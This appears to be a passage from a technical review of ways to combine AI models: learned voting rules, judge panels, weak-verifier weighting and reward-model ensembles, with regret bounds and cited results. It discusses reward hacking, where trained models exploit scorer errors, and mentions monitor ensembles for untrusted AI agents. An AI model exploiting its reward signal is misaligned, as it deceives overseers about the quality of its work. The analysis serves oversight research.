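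### Learning how to vote

Liu and Etesami compare the aggregator with the best possible *vote*, which can be a more demanding standard than the best single model. If *P*\* is the expected accuracy of the best vote and *Pₜ* that of the vote used on question *t*, then

regret = (*P*\* − *P*₁) + … + (*P*\* − *P_T*).

They propose two rules. *Successive expert elimination* gives every model one vote and gradually shrinks the committee:

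1. The rule starts with all the models and estimates each one's accuracy, with a margin of error that narrows as answers come in.
2. When the margins of two models no longer overlap, it considers dropping the weaker one and any models below it.
3. It drops them if they would not make the majority more accurate, even on the most favorable estimate of their accuracy.

The other rule gives the models unequal weights. It searches for the weights that maximize the probability that the correct models hold more than half of the weight. To calculate this probability, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of right and wrong answers in which that happens. It uses optimistic estimates of each model's accuracy, which shrink towards the observed accuracy over time. Nine models have 512 possible combinations of right and wrong answers, and 20 models would have over a million. Liu and Etesami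 acknowledge that the calculation could become too complex for large groups.

The regret bound for elimination is of order *N* ln *T*/ε², where ε is the smallest difference between two models' accuracies. For the weighted rule it is of order √(*NT* ln *T*), under an extra assumption about the estimates. In both cases, regret per question shrinks towards zero. Unlike the guarantee for exponential weights, these bounds assume that the questions come from one fixed distribution, so they don't cover an attacker who changes tactics.

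Liu and Etesami tested the rules on nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in runs on the order of 10,000 questions. After every question, the aggregator received feedback on whether each model had been right, so premise 1 held by design. They used elimination for CommonsenseQA and the weighted rule for the other two tests.

| | GSM8K (mathematics) | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) |
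|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 92.7% | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Best vote | 92.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| Vote learned by their rule | 92.7% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Comparison method | 60.4% | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| Regret of their rule | 587 | 328 | 210 |
| Regret of comparison method | 3,443 | 5,437 | 351 |

Liu and Etesami's rules did far better than the comparison methods, but learning to vote gained little over the best model. On mathematics, the best vote only matched the best model's accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the learned vote gained 1.6 percentage points over the best model, and on BoolQ it was 4.1 points worse. The comparison methods were also weak. On mathematics and BoolQ, the comparison method tried different sets of weights and learned only how well each set had worked, while Liu and Etesami's rule also used every model's own score.

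Exponential weights would have been a more informative comparison. With nine models and 10,000 questions, its expected number of errors is at most about 105 more than the best model's. On mathematics, where the best model and the best vote were equally accurate, that guarantee is much better than the measured regret of 587. The elimination rule's own bound guarantees nothing at this length, because for nine models on CommonsenseQA it is about 64,000 errors, ignoring constants, which is more than the number of questions.

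Liu and Etesami's formula for the accuracy of a vote also assumes that the models' errors are independent. They argue that the guarantees still hold when errors are correlated because the rules use only each model's own accuracy. But individual accuracies can't identify the best committee when models share errors. A rule based on those accuracies may keep three models that fail on the same questions and drop a slightly weaker one that would have corrected their mistakes.

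### Panels of judges

Part of the evidence for judge panels comes from Verga and colleagues (2024). According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, they found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. However, they compared panels with the average judge, and a panel can beat its average member but do worse than its best one.

On RewardBench, the majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy made no difference. Exponential weights would guarantee an expected score of at least about 93.9% if the aggregator learned the right answer after each of the 1,000 items and used a learning rate suited to the best judge's 45 errors.

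The same study tested the *Dawid–Skene method*, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without known answers. It scored 0.8 points higher than a majority vote on one language inference test, 1.3 points lower on another and almost the same on the remaining two datasets. Having the judges reason step by step before answering reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2% and made their errors more correlated. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

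AI judges can make the same errors because they favor the same formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared AI judges with human readers on 30 pairs of responses, each with one response in plain prose and one formatted with markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five AI judges almost always preferred the formatted version, but the human readers did not. A majority vote would keep this bias. With only 30 pairs, the size of the difference is uncertain, but such a consistent preference in four judges is unlikely to be chance.

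### Weak verifiers with estimated weights

Combining models brought much larger gains in a study of *verifiers*, models that score whether an answer is correct. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question. Their method, Weaver, combined the scores of 33 verifiers to select one answer. The verifiers were reward models, which developers train to score responses, and language models prompted to act as judges. The average accuracies over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge were:

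| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest plain average from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest score from one leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, so a plain average gave too much influence to bad ones. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted the weights to all the correctness labels, accuracy was up to 11.2 points higher than with the plain average. But fitting them to only 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average. Their method, Weaver, uses that 1% mainly to estimate how often the answers are right, then infers each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree with each other.

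A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are right, and each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If verifiers *i* and *j* have accuracies *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* and err independently, they agree with probability *A* = *pᵢpⱼ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *pⱼ*), which can be rearranged as

(2*pᵢ* − 1)(2*pⱼ* − 1) = 2*A* − 1.

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknowns, so their accuracies can be calculated without checking any answers. If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming each is better than chance.

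This calculation fails when verifiers make the same errors. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 have the same accuracies as before but share a blind spot, so they agree on 80% of answers instead of 62%. The equations then estimate the three verifiers' accuracies at about 75%, 97% and 82%. Verifier 1 is still the most accurate, but the method ranks it last. Although the method never explicitly treats the majority as correct, it relies on agreement, so shared mistakes can raise a verifier's estimated accuracy.

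Weaver reduces the problem by turning the scores into yes-or-no votes and discarding low-quality verifiers before it estimates the weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that several verifiers together could do up to 8.5% better than the best one alone, but the gains diminished as they added verifiers with similar biases on hard questions. They also tried fitting separate weights to groups of questions with different shares of correct answers, but an operator without an answer key could not sort questions this way.

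The size of the gain depends on the task as well as on the weights. Weaver only has to rank one right answer above the wrong ones, and the 100 attempts nearly always included a right answer. An operator deciding whether to allow a single deletion has no other candidates to compare it with. Weaver could help a coding agent choose one of many patches, as long as at least one is safe.

Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. However, the small model can also learn errors that the verifiers share, and the operator no longer sees the separate verdicts that would show where the verifiers disagree.

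### Reward models under pressure

The verifiers in that experiment scored answers that a model had already written. Training a model to earn high scores can instead teach it to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*. For example, if one reward model overrates long answers, training will produce long answers. An ensemble should make reward hacking harder, because an answer then has to exploit mistakes in several reward models at once.

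Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, both in training and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles whose members had separate initial training generalized better than those whose members differed only in their final training. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

More recent work has reached the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from an ensemble of evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The ensemble smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles can reduce reward hacking if their members'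 errors have no common bias, and warns that members built from the same base model may share mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what happens when a system generates *K* answers and picks the one with the highest average score. If *v* is the variance of the average score's error, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

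√(2*v* ln *K*),

leaving aside errors that affect all answers to a question equally. The bound requires that large errors be rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between judges is 0.5. For the best of 32 answers, the bound is 2.63 points with one judge and 2.04 with five. With infinitely many judges it is still 1.86, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part of the error. Generating more answers increases the bound again.

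Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all five judges add a point for a confident tone, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if confident answers really were one point better. Disagreement among the judges shows only the errors they don't share. To detect shared errors, an operator needs an outside measure of quality, such as an audit or a test that the software has to pass.

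In the main test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. The model writing the answers was so weak that only 36.7% of the questions had a right answer among the 32. Choosing by the plain average of the judges' scores gave a right answer on 10.0% of the questions, compared with 7.5% for the single judge that had done best on separate questions. Four other ways of combining the scores reached 9.2% to 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the plain average. Averaging reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers.

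### When combining models helps

Even a perfect aggregator can gain only on questions that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. Chen writes this as

largest possible gain = share the best model gets wrong − share all models get wrong.

The second term, which sets the ceiling on accuracy described earlier, varied by task:

| | Models | Best model | At least one model right | All models wrong |
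|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

The science questions left the most room for improvement, at 15.4 points. When enough models guess among a few options, one will often be right by luck, so a high ceiling isn't necessarily reachable.

To gain from other models, a system has to identify when to rely on their answers. Chen tested four *routers* with 15 models on a mixed set of easier questions. A router is a program that reads a question and chooses which model should answer it. A perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. The best of the four scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be chance. One router was a language model given a description of each model's strengths, and it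 chose the same model every time.

This result matters for the method that pairs each reviewer with each type of action. If the type doesn't help predict who will be right, the best reviewer will be much the same for every type. An operator should check past records to see whether the best reviewer differs by type before accepting the extra regret that comes with a larger set of pairs.

Chen also tested majority votes by all 455 possible trios from the 15 models. On average, a trio scored 2 points below its best member on the easier questions and 10 points below it on a harder set. But diversity helped when the models were about equally good. Among models with accuracies from 74% to 86.5%, three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than three answers from the best model. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points depending on how the data were split. On mathematics, it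 was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

### Diversity or lower accuracy?

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested whether common measures of diversity can identify good panels. The study covered every trio from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 22 models on TruthfulQA and 20 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents. In every trio, at least one member was right on some question that the best member got wrong, yet voting seldom made use of this:

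| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trios that beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average difference from the best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Trios that beat the member chosen on other questions | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |

The last row is closer to an operator's situation because the model that did best on half of the questions is compared with the vote on the other half. Voting wins more often by this standard but still loses or ties in most cases. Two weaker models outvoted a correct best model 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

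One measure of diversity is the share of questions on which two models are not both right. This measure had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so using it to choose a "diverse" panel mostly meant choosing inaccurate models. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because two models that often fail will rarely both be right, whether or not they complement each other.

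How often models fail together is more informative, and for a trio it determines the result of a vote exactly. Let *B* be the best member's accuracy, *D* the average share of questions that a pair both get wrong, and *F* the share that all three get wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts each question in *F* three times, so at least two models are wrong on a share 3*D* − 2*F* of the questions. The vote's gain over the best member is therefore

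1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*.

In the earlier example of three reviewers (*B* = 90%, *D* = 3%), the gain is 7 points if all three fail together whenever two do, and 1 point if all three never fail together. Kim found that, among trios with similar best and average accuracy, those whose pairs failed together more often tended to gain less. The relationship was clear on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA but uncertain on MuSiQue, and it weakened when Kim controlled for all three members' accuracies.

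Comparing panels with the same average accuracy does not isolate the effect of diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that in such a comparison, an apparent effect of diversity came from the spread in accuracy between members. For example, two panels can both average 80% when one has three members at 80% and the other has members at 95%, 75% and 70%. To beat the best member, a majority vote must exceed 80% in the first panel and 95% in the second.

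*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) studied ensembles of monitors that watch an untrusted AI agent. It found that the monitors' skill mattered, but combining monitors of different origins brought no measurable benefit when their skill was the same.

### How far the experiments match the premises

Of the studies in the table below, only Liu and Etesami's measured regret over a sequence of decisions. Afrin and Shihab also report regret, but they define it as the quality lost on an individual question by not choosing the best available answer.

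| | How the models were combined | Did the aggregator see right answers? | Setting | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Etesami | Committee or weights learned online | After every question | On the order of 10,000 questions | Regret and accuracy |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Equal or learned weights | In advance, for some rules | Four sets of 1,000 items | Accuracy |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Weights estimated from agreement | For 1% of the questions | Four fixed tests | Accuracy |
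| Eisenstein and colleagues | Combined reward | No | Training and choice among answers | Reward |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Combined reward | No | Extended training | Reward and accuracy |
| Afrin and Shihab | Equal or fitted weights | On separate questions | 120 questions | Accuracy and quality lost |
| Chen | Equal votes and trained routers | When training the routers | Fixed tests | Accuracy |
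| Kim | Equal votes | No | 400 to 578 questions | Accuracy |

Of these experiments, only Begin and colleagues' included members that deliberately misreported. It had malicious traders, but each market ran for only 50 questions. Gho and colleagues' market-making test assumed good faith. Overman and Bayati revealed the outcome of every coding task but measured the rate of harm instead of regret.

Premise 3 has had even less testing. When the set of questions is fixed, neither the questions nor the members' answers can change in response to the aggregator, so comparing the aggregator's losses with a member's recorded losses is always meaningful. The reward-model experiments are closer to real oversight because the model in training adapts to its judges. In those experiments, the ensemble's score eventually stopped tracking accuracy, and changing the judges' weights would not have removed the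 errors they all shared.

The fixed tests are also too short to show much benefit from learning. On Kim's 453 MMLU-Pro questions, the general regret bound for three models is about 16 errors, or 3.5% of the questions. The average majority vote fell 3.7 points short of its best member, so the bound is hardly better. Over 10,000 questions from the same source, the bound falls to about 0.7%, while the majority's shortfall would stay about the same.
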